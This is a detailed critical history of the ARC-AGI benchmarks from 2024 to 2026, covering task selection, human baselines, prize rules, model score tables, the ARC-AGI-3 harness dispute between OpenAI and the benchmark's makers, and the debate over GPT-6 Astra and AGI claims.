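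About nine or ten people tried each task on average, according to the paper by Chollet and colleagues. The makers kept a task if at least two people solved it within two attempts and discarded the others as too hard. For tasks with several test inputs, solving one was enough at this stage, though the paper also reports that each task in the evaluation sets was completed by two testers. The makers then divided the remaining tasks so that average human accuracy on the public, semi-private and private sets differed by no more than one percentage point, which dealt with the uneven difficulty of the old sets.

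### Whether the tasks were still easy

ARC Prize's launch table gave two human scores for ARC-AGI-2, 100% for a "human panel" and 60% for the average. The panel score was 100% because the makers had removed every task that fewer than two people solved. No individual scored 100%.

The rule of two is also a weak guarantee that a task is easy. Suppose nine people try a task that only one person in five can solve. The chance that at least two succeed is 1 − 0.8⁹ − 9 × 0.2 × 0.8⁸, or about 56%, so the task would meet the rule more often than not. It would be "solvable by humans", but few people would call it easy.

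The average could err in either direction. The makers counted any look at a task longer than five seconds as an attempt and paid for tasks solved within a fixed time, so a sensible participant would skip anything that looked slow. This probably made people seem worse at the puzzles than they are. The average also depends on what is counted. After selection, people had solved 66% of the test inputs they attempted, or 75% when the results are averaged task by task. Sessions averaged only about 26 attempts, so the study did little to test Chollet's December prediction that a smart person would score over 95% on the whole test.

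The makers' phrase "the same relative ease for humans" is defensible if only accuracy counts, since the average score fell only from 64.2% on ARC-AGI-1 to 60% on ARC-AGI-2, and different people took the two tests. But the new tasks take people several times as long, so the phrase is not defensible on effort. The makers had also criticized the first version because clever people found it too easy, and it is hard to see how they could have fixed that while keeping the test just as easy.

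By the spring of 2025, "easy for humans" therefore covered at least three standards: what regular people find easy (the stopping rule), what a smart person can do without training (the December forecast), and what at least two people out of nine or ten can solve (the selection of tasks). A task can meet one standard and fail another. For example, a puzzle that a fifth of people can solve is part of the residual gap under the third standard but not under the first.

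This made no practical difference yet, because o3 scored far below every human figure. In *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* (2025), Yarrow Bouchard compared the 3% with the 60% human figure and concluded that the economist Tyler Cowen was wrong to call the released o3 AGI. Bouchard also held that a high score would not have shown that o3 was AGI. The benchmark's makers gave fair notice of this for ARC-AGI-2, whatever one thinks of their record on ARC-AGI-1. The Decoder reported at the launch, before any system had done well on the new version, that according to the makers, systems could solve both versions without reaching AGI.

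A score of 3% on ARC-AGI-2 was too low to mean much. Chollet and colleagues treat anything under 5% as noise, and the program that won the 2020 contest got 1.6%. In April the makers acknowledged that ARC-AGI-1 was still "a more sensitive tool" for telling current models apart, and that ARC-AGI-2 was meant for stronger future models. Only a preview model that nobody could buy and the combined competition programs came close to saturating ARC-AGI-1. The old test still worked for the models people could use, and the makers kept reporting scores on both versions.

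### The Grand Prize moves to the new tasks

On the day of the o3 result, ARC Prize promised to keep offering the Grand Prize until someone produced an efficient, open-source solution that scored 85%. It did not specify which version of the benchmark, but the preceding sentence announced that ARC-AGI-2 would launch with the 2025 competition, which suggested that it meant the new version. Earlier that month, ARC Prize had promised to hold the contest every year "until ARC-AGI is defeated", in a post that also mentioned the new version. Once "ARC-AGI" was the name of a series, that promise no longer referred to a particular set of puzzles.

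In March they settled the question by replacing the old tasks with the new ones.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
| Mark for the Grand Prize | 85% | 85% |
| Grand Prize | $600,000 | $700,000 |
| Computing per entry | About $10 | About $50 |
| Score of the 2024 winning entry | 53.5% | About 3% |

The makers literally kept the promise, since the competition continued and the target remained 85%. They announced the change before the new contest opened, raised the prize and allowed more computing power. Nobody had reached 85% under the contest rules, so nobody lost money they had won. They also had good reasons to retire the old private tasks, which contestants had been probing since 2020.

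But 85% of the new tasks was a much higher standard, as the last row of the table shows. The 81% ensemble had also come within four points of the old mark on the tasks that decided the prize, although a large ensemble might not have run within the contest's limits. A team that had spent 2024 on ARC-AGI-1, trusting Knoop's remark that the contest would return "until we get 85%", could fairly feel that the target had been raised just as the field approached it.

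The December post makes this harder to defend, because the makers said there that an open-source replication of o3, "facilitated by the ARC Prize competition in 2025", would be crucial for research. Three months later they estimated that the o3 preview, at its cheaper setting, would score about 4% on the tasks that contestants now faced. A team that produced an open-source replication of o3 and made it cheap enough to enter would have had no chance of the Grand Prize. Higher standards may well have been better for research, and the makers were entitled to set them for a new contest, but they could have said in December which tasks the 85% referred to.

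ARC Prize lists a best score of 24.0% on the private set for 2025, and the Grand Prize went unclaimed again.

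## ARC-AGI-2 falls and ARC-AGI-3 replaces it, mid-2025 to spring 2026

NVARC, a team at the chip maker Nvidia, won the 2025 competition with a score of 24.03%, using about $0.20 of computing per task. Commercial models, which could not enter the contest, had already scored higher when the makers announced the winners in December. In February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think reached 84.6%, which on a set of 120 tasks is about half a task short of the 85% mark.

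| Date | System | ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | o3 as released, medium effort | 2.9% | |
| November 2025 | NVARC (private set) | 24.0% | $0.20 |
| By 5 December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| By 5 December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's software | 54% | About $31 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2, highest effort | 52.9% | $1.90 |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.1% | $0.96 |
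| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 84.6% | |

The makers' review of the year (ARC Prize, 2025) reports the two results from early December. Poetiq, an outside developer, had wrapped Gemini 3 Pro in a "refinement loop", software that has the model propose a solution, check it and revise it. This raised the model's ARC-AGI-2 score from 31% to 54% but made each task nearly forty times as expensive. Two months later, Gemini 3.1 Pro did much better for under a dollar per task. *Gemini Takes the Lead* gives its score as 77.1%. The makers' own post, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, gives 77%, along with 98% on ARC-AGI-1.

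By February, commercial models had passed the 60% that the makers gave as average human accuracy on ARC-AGI-2. They were also cheaper than people. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* compares GPT-5.2's $1.90 per task with the $5 that human testers earned for each task they solved. The only human figure still above the models was the panel's 100%. ARC-AGI-2 had lasted eleven months, compared with five years for ARC-AGI-1.

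That was faster than the makers had led people to expect. On their ARC-AGI-2 page, which has the heading "Scale is Not Enough", they call for new algorithms or new kinds of system to match human efficiency. In December 2025 they revised this, judging that closing the remaining gap to 85% was mostly an engineering problem, while closing the efficiency gap still needed "science and ideas". Gemini 3.1 Pro's price makes even the revised view look doubtful, at least if efficiency means cost. However, outsiders can't tell whether Google had a new idea.

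### Whether the models had learned the format

The benchmark's makers, however, argued that scores had risen partly because the models had absorbed so much ARC material in training that the puzzles were no longer really new to them.

The makers' evidence came from a test of Gemini 3 Deep Think in late 2025. ARC tasks are stored as grids of numbers from 0 to 9. Only human viewers see them as colours, with 3 as green and 6 as magenta. The prompt contained the numbers but did not mention ARC-AGI or any colours, yet the model's reasoning included the words "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid", with both colours correct. Nothing about the number 3 suggests green, so the model had almost certainly learned the colour code in training and recognised the format from the grids alone.

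This is good evidence that the model knew ARC, but no evidence that it had seen the private tasks. The makers publish more than a thousand training tasks, and the colours appear wherever anyone has drawn those tasks. The makers' reference for the quoted line also points to a dataset of results on the public tasks, so the model could even have seen that particular puzzle without a leak. Knowing that 3 is green also doesn't tell a solver what a puzzle's rule is.

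*ARC-AGI-3* also argues that familiarity with ARC can lead to a higher score. A developer can ask a model to invent puzzles in the ARC style, have it solve them, keep the solutions that a program confirms as correct, and train the model on the reasoning that led to them. Repeating this could produce millions of practice puzzles. The model would not have seen a private task before, but it would have practised on similar ones, so it would have much less to work out during the test.

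The argument depends on the private tasks resembling the public ones, and in ARC-AGI-2 they do by design. Chollet and colleagues matched the evaluation sets closely to fix the uneven difficulty of ARC-AGI-1, but this also meant that practice on imitations of the public tasks would carry over to the private ones. The resemblance also weakens the usual check for overfitting, which is to see whether a model does better on public tasks than on private ones. Memorising the public answers would produce such a difference, but training on millions of lookalikes might improve a model's scores equally on both.

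NVARC's entry relied heavily on artificial puzzles and won, which shows that the method can help. The makers were not being hypocritical in giving it first prize, because the contest rewards any method that works within its limits and requires winners to publish theirs. Everyone can therefore see how much preparation went into the score, which only Google can see for Gemini.

ARC Prize offered the colour code as evidence of overfitting, but had no estimate of the effect on scores. In December, it conceded that "we are not precisely sure how much" the overfitting helped, and that it could not tell whether the overfitting was deliberate. It could have tested the effect by presenting the same tasks in an unfamiliar notation, or by writing new grid puzzles unlike the public ones, and looking for a drop in the score.

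### Replacing a test and discounting a pass

The overfitting argument bears on the narrow question of whether a high score on ARC-AGI-2 still shows that a system can handle unfamiliar problems. The makers could justify a new test without it. One model had scored 98% on ARC-AGI-1 and another near 85% on ARC-AGI-2, so the grid puzzles would soon stop separating strong systems, whatever the reason for the scores. The makers could also deny that Gemini was AGI without the argument, because they had said when they released ARC-AGI-2 that a system could solve both versions without being AGI.

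On that point the ARC Prize team behaved better than critics of the series tend to admit. They published their suspicion on 5 December 2025, when the best verified score was 54%, so it was not an excuse made up after a system had passed. The suspicion was reasonable, although the evidence for it was thin. They also admitted that their private sets, which they had designed to prevent overfitting, no longer did so reliably.

 

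The 2025 competition gave a further reason for doubt. The Tiny Recursive Model, which won the prize for best paper, has 7 million parameters, a tiny fraction of a commercial model's. It scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, more than twice the released o3's score on the newer test. Like the combined competition programs of 2024, it solved some of these puzzles but could do little else. However, its 8% is far below Gemini's 77%, and Gemini can also do many other tasks.

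The makers are less convincing when they use the same scores for two purposes. *ARC-AGI-3* says that progress on ARC-AGI-2 "precisely corroborated" the reasoning ability of modern models, then argues a few paragraphs later that training on lookalike puzzles had inflated that progress. Both can be partly true, but the more of the rise that training explains, the less the scores corroborate reasoning and the less credit the models deserve for passing. The paper doesn't estimate how much it explains, so "precisely" is the wrong word.

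### When the makers planned the third version

ARC-AGI-3 was public knowledge almost a year before ARC-AGI-2 fell. Bouchard's *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, online by 2 May 2025, mentions it as a later test, and in a talk that year Chollet said its release was planned for 2026. From 18 July to 19 August 2025, the makers ran a preview contest with three public games and three hidden ones. They therefore did not invent ARC-AGI-3 in response to high scores on ARC-AGI-2. The dates also show that ARC-AGI-2 was not going to be the last version, whatever anyone scored on it.

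The preview also influenced the final design. The winner, StochasticGoose, scored 12.58% by learning which moves changed the picture on the screen. Both it and the runner-up searched for a winning combination by trying as many moves as they could. In the finished benchmark, the makers penalised wasted moves and required that random play solve a level no more than once in 10,000 tries, though they were more lenient with introductory levels.

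ARC-AGI-3's makers also changed how the private tasks relate to the public ones. The launch post advertised "hundreds" of games, but the released sets contain 135, of which 25 are public. The 110 unpublished games are harder than the public ones and deliberately unlike them. This difference directly addresses the overfitting problem, and the makers could have introduced it with grid puzzles too. They switched to games for a separate reason, to test exploration and goal-setting.

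ARC-AGI-2 stayed in the competition for one final year alongside the new games, with better terms for contestants than in 2025. The makers guaranteed that the best team would receive the ARC-AGI-2 Grand Prize.

### How the games are scored

Only moves that act on the game count, so a model can reason for as long as it likes between them. If *h* is the human baseline for a level and *a* is the system's number of moves, then

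level score = (*h* / *a*)², up to a maximum of 115%.

An unfinished level scores zero. The score for a game is a weighted average in which level 1 counts once, level 2 twice and so on, because the early levels are meant to be easy. A game's score cannot exceed the weighted share of levels the system finished. The total score is the unweighted average of all the game scores.

Take a game of five levels in which a system finishes the first four:

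| Level (weight) | Human baseline | System's moves | Level score | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 25% | 0.50 |
| 3 | 30 | 60 | 25% | 0.75 |
| 4 | 40 | 50 | 64% | 2.56 |
| 5 | 50 | Not finished | 0% | 0 |

The weighted scores add up to 4.81 out of 15, so the system gets 32% for a game it has mostly completed. Perfect play on those four levels would have earned only 66.7%, according to ARC Prize's scoring guide. The makers square the ratio of human moves to system moves because otherwise a system that needed twice as many moves as a person would still earn half marks, which they considered too generous.

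At release, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.37%, GPT-5.4 0.26%, Claude Opus 4.6 0.25% and Grok 4.20 0%. These scores mean that the models left most levels unfinished. Slow but successful play would have scored higher, even after squaring, because the makers stopped a run once a system had used five times the human number of moves on a level. A system that finished every level just inside that limit would have scored around 4%, or somewhat less if the limit was based on a slower human figure than the baseline.

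### "Humans score 100%"

ARC Prize summed up the result in its launch post as "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." The two numbers measure different things. The 0.26% is an efficiency score for one model, which was not the best of the four. The 100% means that for every game, at least two of about ten testers finished all the levels. As with ARC-AGI-2, this was a condition for including a game, and the makers revised or dropped games that failed it.

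Three weeks later, ARC Prize published its records for the 25 public games in *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*. The table adds up to 342 plays and 145 complete solutions, a success rate of 42%. All ten people who tested r11l finished it. Only two of fourteen finished bp35, though several more reached its last level. Two of twelve finished sp80, and most never got past its fourth level. ARC Prize describes the private games as significantly harder, including for people, and has not released the human results for them.

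In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI applied the makers' scoring rule to the human records and estimated that the average tester scored 48%. OpenAI had an interest in a low human figure because it was arguing that the benchmark understated its models' abilities, but 48% fits the makers' own data. People who gave up on a game still earned credit for the levels they had finished, which would raise the average above the 42% who completed everything, while slow play would lower it.

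The average falls so far below 100% because the baseline comes only from people who finish. Suppose six of ten testers complete a level, in 10, 12, 15, 18, 24 and 30 moves. Under the current rule, the baseline is the fourth-best result, 18 moves, which sets the "human" score of 100%. The three fastest players get the maximum of 115%, the fourth gets 100%, and the last two get 56% and 36%. The four who failed get 0%, so the average for all ten testers is 54%.

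At launch the rule was even stricter. The baseline was the second-best player, 12 moves in this example, and no level could score more than 100%, so the same ten people would have averaged 35%. ARC Prize relaxed both rules on 14 April 2026, according to its *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026). It explained that in at least one level an unlucky early choice could ruin a player's score, and that someone who beat the baseline on almost every level could still score below 100% because of one poor level. It estimated the net effect at about half a percentage point, far less than in the invented example above. The change lowered the pass mark, and ARC Prize announced it with reasons while the models were still close to zero, so it can't be called moving the goalposts away from AI.

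The headline still drew criticism. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* warned that people and machines were not measured on the same scale. The commenter momom2, in *momom2's Shortform*, called the contrast "basically p-hacking", the practice of adjusting an analysis until it gives the desired result. That overstates the problem, because the makers published the rule and much of the data, so outsiders could work out what the 100% meant. They had also paid testers for finishing games, not for using fewer moves, which probably made the baseline easier for AI to match. But "humans score 100%" is a misleading description of how people do.

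In March 2026 the error didn't change the conclusion, since 48% is still more than a hundred times the best model's score. It matters once models improve, because a system could overtake the average tester while its official score suggested it was only halfway to human level. GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% with the standard harness that September would already be above OpenAI's estimate, allowing for the harder set of games. The makers had presented the human dataset as "the receipt" for their statement that AGI had not arrived. Whether the dataset supports that statement depends on whether AGI has to match an average person or the typical successful player on every game.

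### Whether the earlier versions predicted anything

The makers defend the series partly by pointing to its record. According to the launch post, earlier versions "predicted and tracked" the big advances in AI, including reasoning models and coding agents. *ARC-AGI-3* claims that ARC-AGI-1 was the only benchmark at the time to identify precisely when leading AI systems began to reason fluidly. If these claims are right, each version served its purpose and replacing it was justified.

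There is good evidence that ARC-AGI-1 tracks something real, even allowing for o3's training on ARC tasks. Scores took four years to rise by five percentage points, as Chollet noted in the announcement of the o3 result that Willison quotes, while models grew enormously and improved on most other tests. Scores then jumped with o3, which used a different method.

ARC Prize's blog index dates its results for OpenAI's o1 to 13 September 2024, the day after OpenAI released the preview, and its o3 results to 20 December, the day OpenAI announced that model. In both cases OpenAI had already built the system, and by the time of the September results it had already said publicly that o1 could reason. The benchmark's makers recognised the breakthrough promptly and generously in December, but they had not predicted it. In 2024 they had predicted that scaling up ordinary language models would not be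 enough. That forecast held up fairly well, and it deserves more credit than the vaguer claim in the launch post. The paper offers no comparison with other tests to support the claim that ARC-AGI-1 was the only benchmark to detect the breakthrough.

The dates fit coding agents worse. Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code, one of the two products the makers name, in February 2025, a month before ARC-AGI-2 came out. The best scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose mainly between November 2025 and February 2026, when programmers had been using such tools for months. The makers can fairly reply that the tools improved greatly towards the end of 2025, in step with the scores, in which case ARC-AGI-2 would again be a gauge of progress already under way.

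### Chollet's forecast for the new test

In February 2026, a month before ARC-AGI-3's release, Chollet wrote that he expected models to saturate it in "about one year". He added that models did very badly with a minimal harness, but that if big labs targeted the benchmark "like they did for ARC-2, numbers will go up fast". Both quotations come from a reader who linked to his post in a Hacker News discussion opened by intenex.

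This is more definite than the evidence allowed. Two months earlier the makers had written that they could not tell whether the overfitting on ARC-AGI-2 was deliberate, and they repeated this in the ARC-AGI-3 paper that spring. It also fits poorly with their hopes for the new format. In December they had thought the games would require new ideas, and they had made the private games unlike the public ones so that practice would help less, but Chollet evidently still expected practice to help a good deal.

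The timing of Chollet's forecast counts against the moving-goalposts charge. Before anyone outside could test a model on the finished benchmark, he had said publicly that it would probably last about a year, so he can't have thought that only AGI could achieve a high score. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% under one set-up after six months, and Chollet acknowledged that progress had been about twice as fast as he expected.

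## The dispute over test conditions in ARC-AGI-3, July to September 2026

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, its makers' policy ruled out the set-up that later gave GPT-6 Astra its 99.9% score. The games did not change in between, and the scoring changed only with the April correction. But in July OpenAI complained that the official harness handicapped its models, and in September the makers published a second official score from a harness without that handicap.

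### The policy at release

The makers intended the official leaderboard to help the public judge how close AI systems were to general intelligence, which they took to mean handling problems that nobody had designed or trained the system for. In *ARC-AGI-3* they therefore promised to discount gains from targeting the benchmark. They would test each model through its company's general-purpose API, the interface that outside programs use to reach it, with the same short prompt for every model and no added tools. They compared this to testing a person who walked into their testing centre without having heard of the games.

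The makers of ARC-AGI-3 worried that developers would use their knowledge of the public games. To show how little a score on those games could mean, the makers released a program that gets 100% on all of them by replaying human moves. They also worried about harnesses built for this type of game in general, because programmers who put enough of their own strategy into a harness raise the score without making the model better at anything else.

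The makers had some evidence for the second worry. They hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tried them on the whole public set. With a harness from Duke, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of a game called TR87, but it scored 0% on BP35 with or without the harness. The makers concluded that success on familiar games does not carry over to unfamiliar ones. Their example supports this conclusion poorly, because TR87 is not one of the three games they name as targets. Unless the researchers had come across the variant some other way, the harness did carry over to one new game. In addition, most human testers failed to finish BP35.

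Software has to pass each picture to the model and determine how much of the history to include. The benchmark's makers described their approach as using no harness, but their software carried forward the model's visible replies, as stated in the prompt, and left out the private reasoning that came before them.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the semi-private games in July 2026. Later that month, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%. OpenAI found Sol's result puzzling because the model had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem in mathematics, and had beaten the video game Pokémon FireRed. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* had already examined why an earlier OpenAI model did badly, using 160 replays and reasoning traces from two models that had both scored under 0.5%. OpenAI followed that example with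 Sol and published its findings on 29 July.

It blamed two features of the official harness. The first was that the harness discarded the private reasoning that OpenAI trains its models to write before they reply. Sol could see its past moves and the brief notes it had attached to them, but not the plans and insights behind them, so it had to work out the game again at every move.

The second was that the harness dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. A grid of 64 by 64 cells takes up at least 4,096 characters, so the model could see at most 42 grids. The sixth level of one public game, vc33, takes about 50 moves. By the end of that level, a model could no longer see how it had begun, or any of the earlier levels that were supposed to teach the rules.

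OpenAI ran the public games again with two settings that it uses in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding agent. One keeps the model's private reasoning from move to move. The other, called compaction, summarises old material when the history gets too long. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much output. OpenAI gave no separate scores for the two settings, so it is unclear which helped more.

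These figures do not show that Sol had overtaken Claude Opus 5, because Sol's new score of 38.3% came from the public games and Opus 5's 30.2% from the semi-private ones. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* nevertheless compared the two directly. If the settings had helped Sol by the same proportion on the semi-private games, its 7.8% would have become about 22%. This is a rough guess, and the makers' statements about the two sets don't help refine it. *ARC-AGI-3* calls the private games significantly harder, but ARC Prize's current testing policy describes the public games as harder than the semi-private ones. Sol's two scores with the official harness fit the paper's description better.

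OpenAI had the better argument about comparing models with people. The testing policy aims to give people and machines the same procedure, but the human players could remember their reasoning from one move to the next, while Sol lost its reasoning after every move and had only its notes. The human baseline therefore comes from people with an advantage that the models lacked.

The makers can reply that a model was free to put its plans in its visible reply, and that knowing what to write down is a useful ability. GPT-6 Astra was later found to be good at it. ARC Prize found that the model had invented a compact notation for its notes. For example, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" records a planned sequence of changes to two coloured mechanisms. The official harness therefore tested a real ability, but it combined note-taking with the exploring and planning that ARC-AGI-3 was built to measure.

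### Chollet's line between settings and custom software

Chollet accepted much of the complaint. In a reply that The Decoder quotes, he ruled out harnesses that are "custom-made to solve the benchmark" or contain knowledge of its format. But he considered general API settings fair if they "were not developed for ARC-AGI-3" and every customer could use them. He added that the benchmark's makers had been discussing with OpenAI how best to test its models, especially with compaction, and he welcomed the company's progress.

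This is more permissive than the policy at release, but it is also meant to keep out preparation for the test. It is clear in simple cases. The program that replays human moves fails because it contains the solutions. OpenAI's two settings pass because the company uses them in its ordinary products and offers them to any developer.

Other software is harder to classify. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, introduced a harness called Schema, which has a model write a game's rules as a program, check the program against what happens in the game, and use it to plan moves. Schema scored about 99% on the public games in July using Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, and 95% with GPT-5.6. When a game scored below 80, the researchers reran it with a stronger model or setting and kept the better result, which accounts for part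 of this performance. If the developers built Schema for ARC-AGI-3, Chollet's rule would exclude it for that purpose alone, even if the software contained no knowledge of any particular game. Yet its method of forming a hypothesis, writing it as code and testing it is very general.

A harness can also start out general and become specialised. Karten's *Continual Harness* describes a harness that lets a model store memories, write reusable skills, call on helper agents and revise its own prompt. The developers first tried it on Pokémon Red and Emerald, with no tools made for those games, and later finished a version that addressed the demands of ARC-AGI-3. Chollet's rule doesn't specify how much adaptation turns a general tool into a custom one.

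The rule also depends on who offers the software. If a company built Schema's method into its API as a general feature, the same method could become acceptable. *ARC-AGI-3* predicted that the best general ideas from outside harnesses would end up inside the companies' own products. It gave the example of prompting a model to reason step by step, which began as an outside technique and led to OpenAI's o1. That is a good reason to accept such features once companies adopt them, but the benchmark's makers can't see what happens behind an API, so they would struggle to tell whether a company had developed a feature with their games in mind.

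Even OpenAI's settings could be seen as overfitting, because the company proposed them after studying how its model failed at these games. The benchmark's makers had earlier counted hand-picked configuration choices, such as which tools to include, as overfitting. The best defence is that OpenAI was already using both settings in its products, so it had little room to search for a combination that would improve its score. It is also much easier to check whether a setting is standard in a company's products than why the company developed it.

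Chollet acknowledged that letting each company use its own settings creates "a potential parity issue", but he would accept this if the companies clearly reported the settings and the cost. ARC Prize put more weight on parity in its response. It defended the standard approach, which uses no provider-specific settings, as a way to keep comparisons fair.

The same interface can affect models differently. A model that thinks in private loses most of that work after each move, while one that thinks in its visible reply keeps it. According to The Decoder, people also disputed whether the benchmark's makers had tested OpenAI's models through an older type of API that lacked features Anthropic's API already had. If they had, the July scores were not fully comparable even under the official harness. Letting companies use their own settings can instead make a company with better memory software appear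 to have a better model. Someone choosing a product may not mind, since they get the software as well, but a researcher comparing the models themselves would.

### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in early September, the benchmark's makers published results from both set-ups. They now call their own the standard harness. The other, the "provider adapter", uses the two settings OpenAI recommended in July. They ran Astra on the semi-private games at six levels of reasoning effort.

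| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

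With the adapter, Astra did better and cost less at every level. Even with reasoning switched off, it beat its best score under the standard set-up by 34 points. The makers also compared games that Astra had solved under both set-ups, this time including public games. In those games, Astra used 49% fewer tokens and ran about 3.7 times as fast with the adapter.

One pair of results supports OpenAI's diagnosis. With the standard harness, Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning as with low reasoning. The makers don't explain this, but a model with private reasoning switched off probably works through more of the problem in its visible reply, which the standard harness keeps. At low effort, it would do some of that work in private, and the harness would then discard it. With the adapter, which keeps both the visible reply and the private reasoning, Astra no longer scores higher with no reasoning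 than with low reasoning.

The adapter scores differ too little to mean much, since the makers' policy is to run each test only once. OpenAI nevertheless chose the highest. According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the draft OpenAI sent to journalists before the launch gave the 98.6% scored at maximum effort, and the published announcement replaced it with the near-perfect score.

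The makers based their comparison with people on the 98.6% run, in which Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels and averaged 51.7% fewer moves per level. Since the baseline leaves out people who failed a level, Astra was beating successful players. The makers admitted that before the launch they had expected AI systems to need many more moves than people, even when they solved a game. They now report that once a leading model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person.

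The 99.9% run cost about $342 a game over the 55 semi-private games, while the benchmark's makers paid human testers roughly $13 for each game attempted, plus $5 for each one completed. Every run in the table also exceeded the makers' own $10,000 limit for a semi-private run, which they had applied to o3, so this is another condition they relaxed in the machines' favour. They had known since the spring that testing a strong model on ARC-AGI-3 could cost tens of thousands of dollars, and they should have changed the limit or explained the exception.

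### Two official answers

The makers now publish both scores because they think the two harnesses measure different things. The standard harness compares models under one minimal interface, while the adapter measures how well a model does with the memory features its own company designed for it. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* defines both.

The choice of harness can change which company comes first. In the makers' December results, as Faisal reports them, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapter and 70.3% with the standard harness. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led on the standard harness with 81.2%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% with the adapter and 49.8% without it.

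People often quote the scores without giving the test conditions. TNW found that many reports, including its own launch coverage, had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Astra's score came from the adapter and Sol's from the standard harness. On the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement. ARC Prize's summary table makes the same mistake easy because it lists only one ARC-AGI-3 score for each model, 7.78% for GPT-5.6 and 99.95% for GPT-6. Running Sol with the adapter on the semi-private games would show how much of the difference between those two scores comes from the model.

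TNW goes too far the other way in arguing that an assembled system scored 99.9% while OpenAI sells a model. TNW acknowledges that any developer can use the adapter's features. The 62.7% score also came from a model and a harness, and that harness discarded part of the model's work.

The benchmark's makers moved the goalposts in the machines' favour. Chollet accepted general API settings over the summer, before Astra's results came out, and the makers then counted the result. They wrote that Astra had surpassed the human baseline and "clears this bar", though this was true only of the adapter runs. If they had been determined to deny machines a pass, they could have published only the 62.7% and cited their original policy.

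However, their definition of beating the benchmark did not name a harness, which left room for a later argument. They now also write that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness. A critic can therefore cite the official 99.9% figure to say that AI has beaten the test, while a sceptic can cite the official 62.7% figure to say that it has not.

The sceptic's figure is less useful for a comparison with people, because nobody has shown that people can easily play these games while forgetting their reasoning after every move. The missing 37 points are therefore not evidence of a remaining gap.

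## Human-level scores, the claim of AGI and plans for ARC-AGI-4, September to December 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended a briefing for reporters with the words "Welcome to the AGI era." According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, he said he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. He thought that in a couple of years people would date the creation of AGI to around the time of the release, and said, "I think it might be about this model."

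ARC-AGI-3's makers agreed with OpenAI about Astra's score but disagreed about what followed from it. In a statement on OpenAI's launch page, they said Astra was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark", and their own post called the results a major milestone. But the post also said that they were not claiming Astra was AGI. Mike Knoop wrote separately, as TNW reports, that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

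Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, read Brockman's claim as a claim about history rather than a measurement. He pointed out that the first smartphone began the smartphone era even though it lacked most features of today's phones. On this reading, nobody could have refuted Brockman in September, because only hindsight can show when an era began. Bauschard's own verdict was "proto-AGI". He saw a major advance in computer use and rapid learning, but no evidence yet of open-ended invention or of superiority at most economically valuable work.

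### What the makers had said before the result

In their September post, the makers wrote that they had "made it clear" at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that saturating it would not be "proof of achieving AGI". ARC Prize's launch post of 25 March does not say this. It describes a gap between AI that follows instructions and AI that can "genuinely explore, learn, and adapt in unfamiliar situations", and invites people to help close it. The makers may have given the warning in the technical paper they published that day or at their public event, where Chollet discussed how to measure progress towards AGI with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. But the launch post was the obvious place for it.

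Anyone who had followed the series closely did have advance notice. The makers had said much the same about the earlier versions, and in February Chollet had predicted that models would saturate the new version in about a year. Most of the other reasons they gave in September were not new either.

| Reason given in September 2026 | Earlier statements |
|---|---|
| A top score is not proof of AGI | Chollet said this of ARC-AGI-1 in December 2024, and the makers said it of the first two versions in March 2025 |
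| The games have closed-ended goals | Chollet called the grid format "overly close-ended" in 2019, and the makers' 2024 definition of AGI required solving open-ended problems |
| The scope and format are narrow | Chollet wrote in 2019 that ARC aimed at generalization within one area of activity, a level below general intelligence |
| The games are deterministic | None in the launch post, though the makers designed the games this way |

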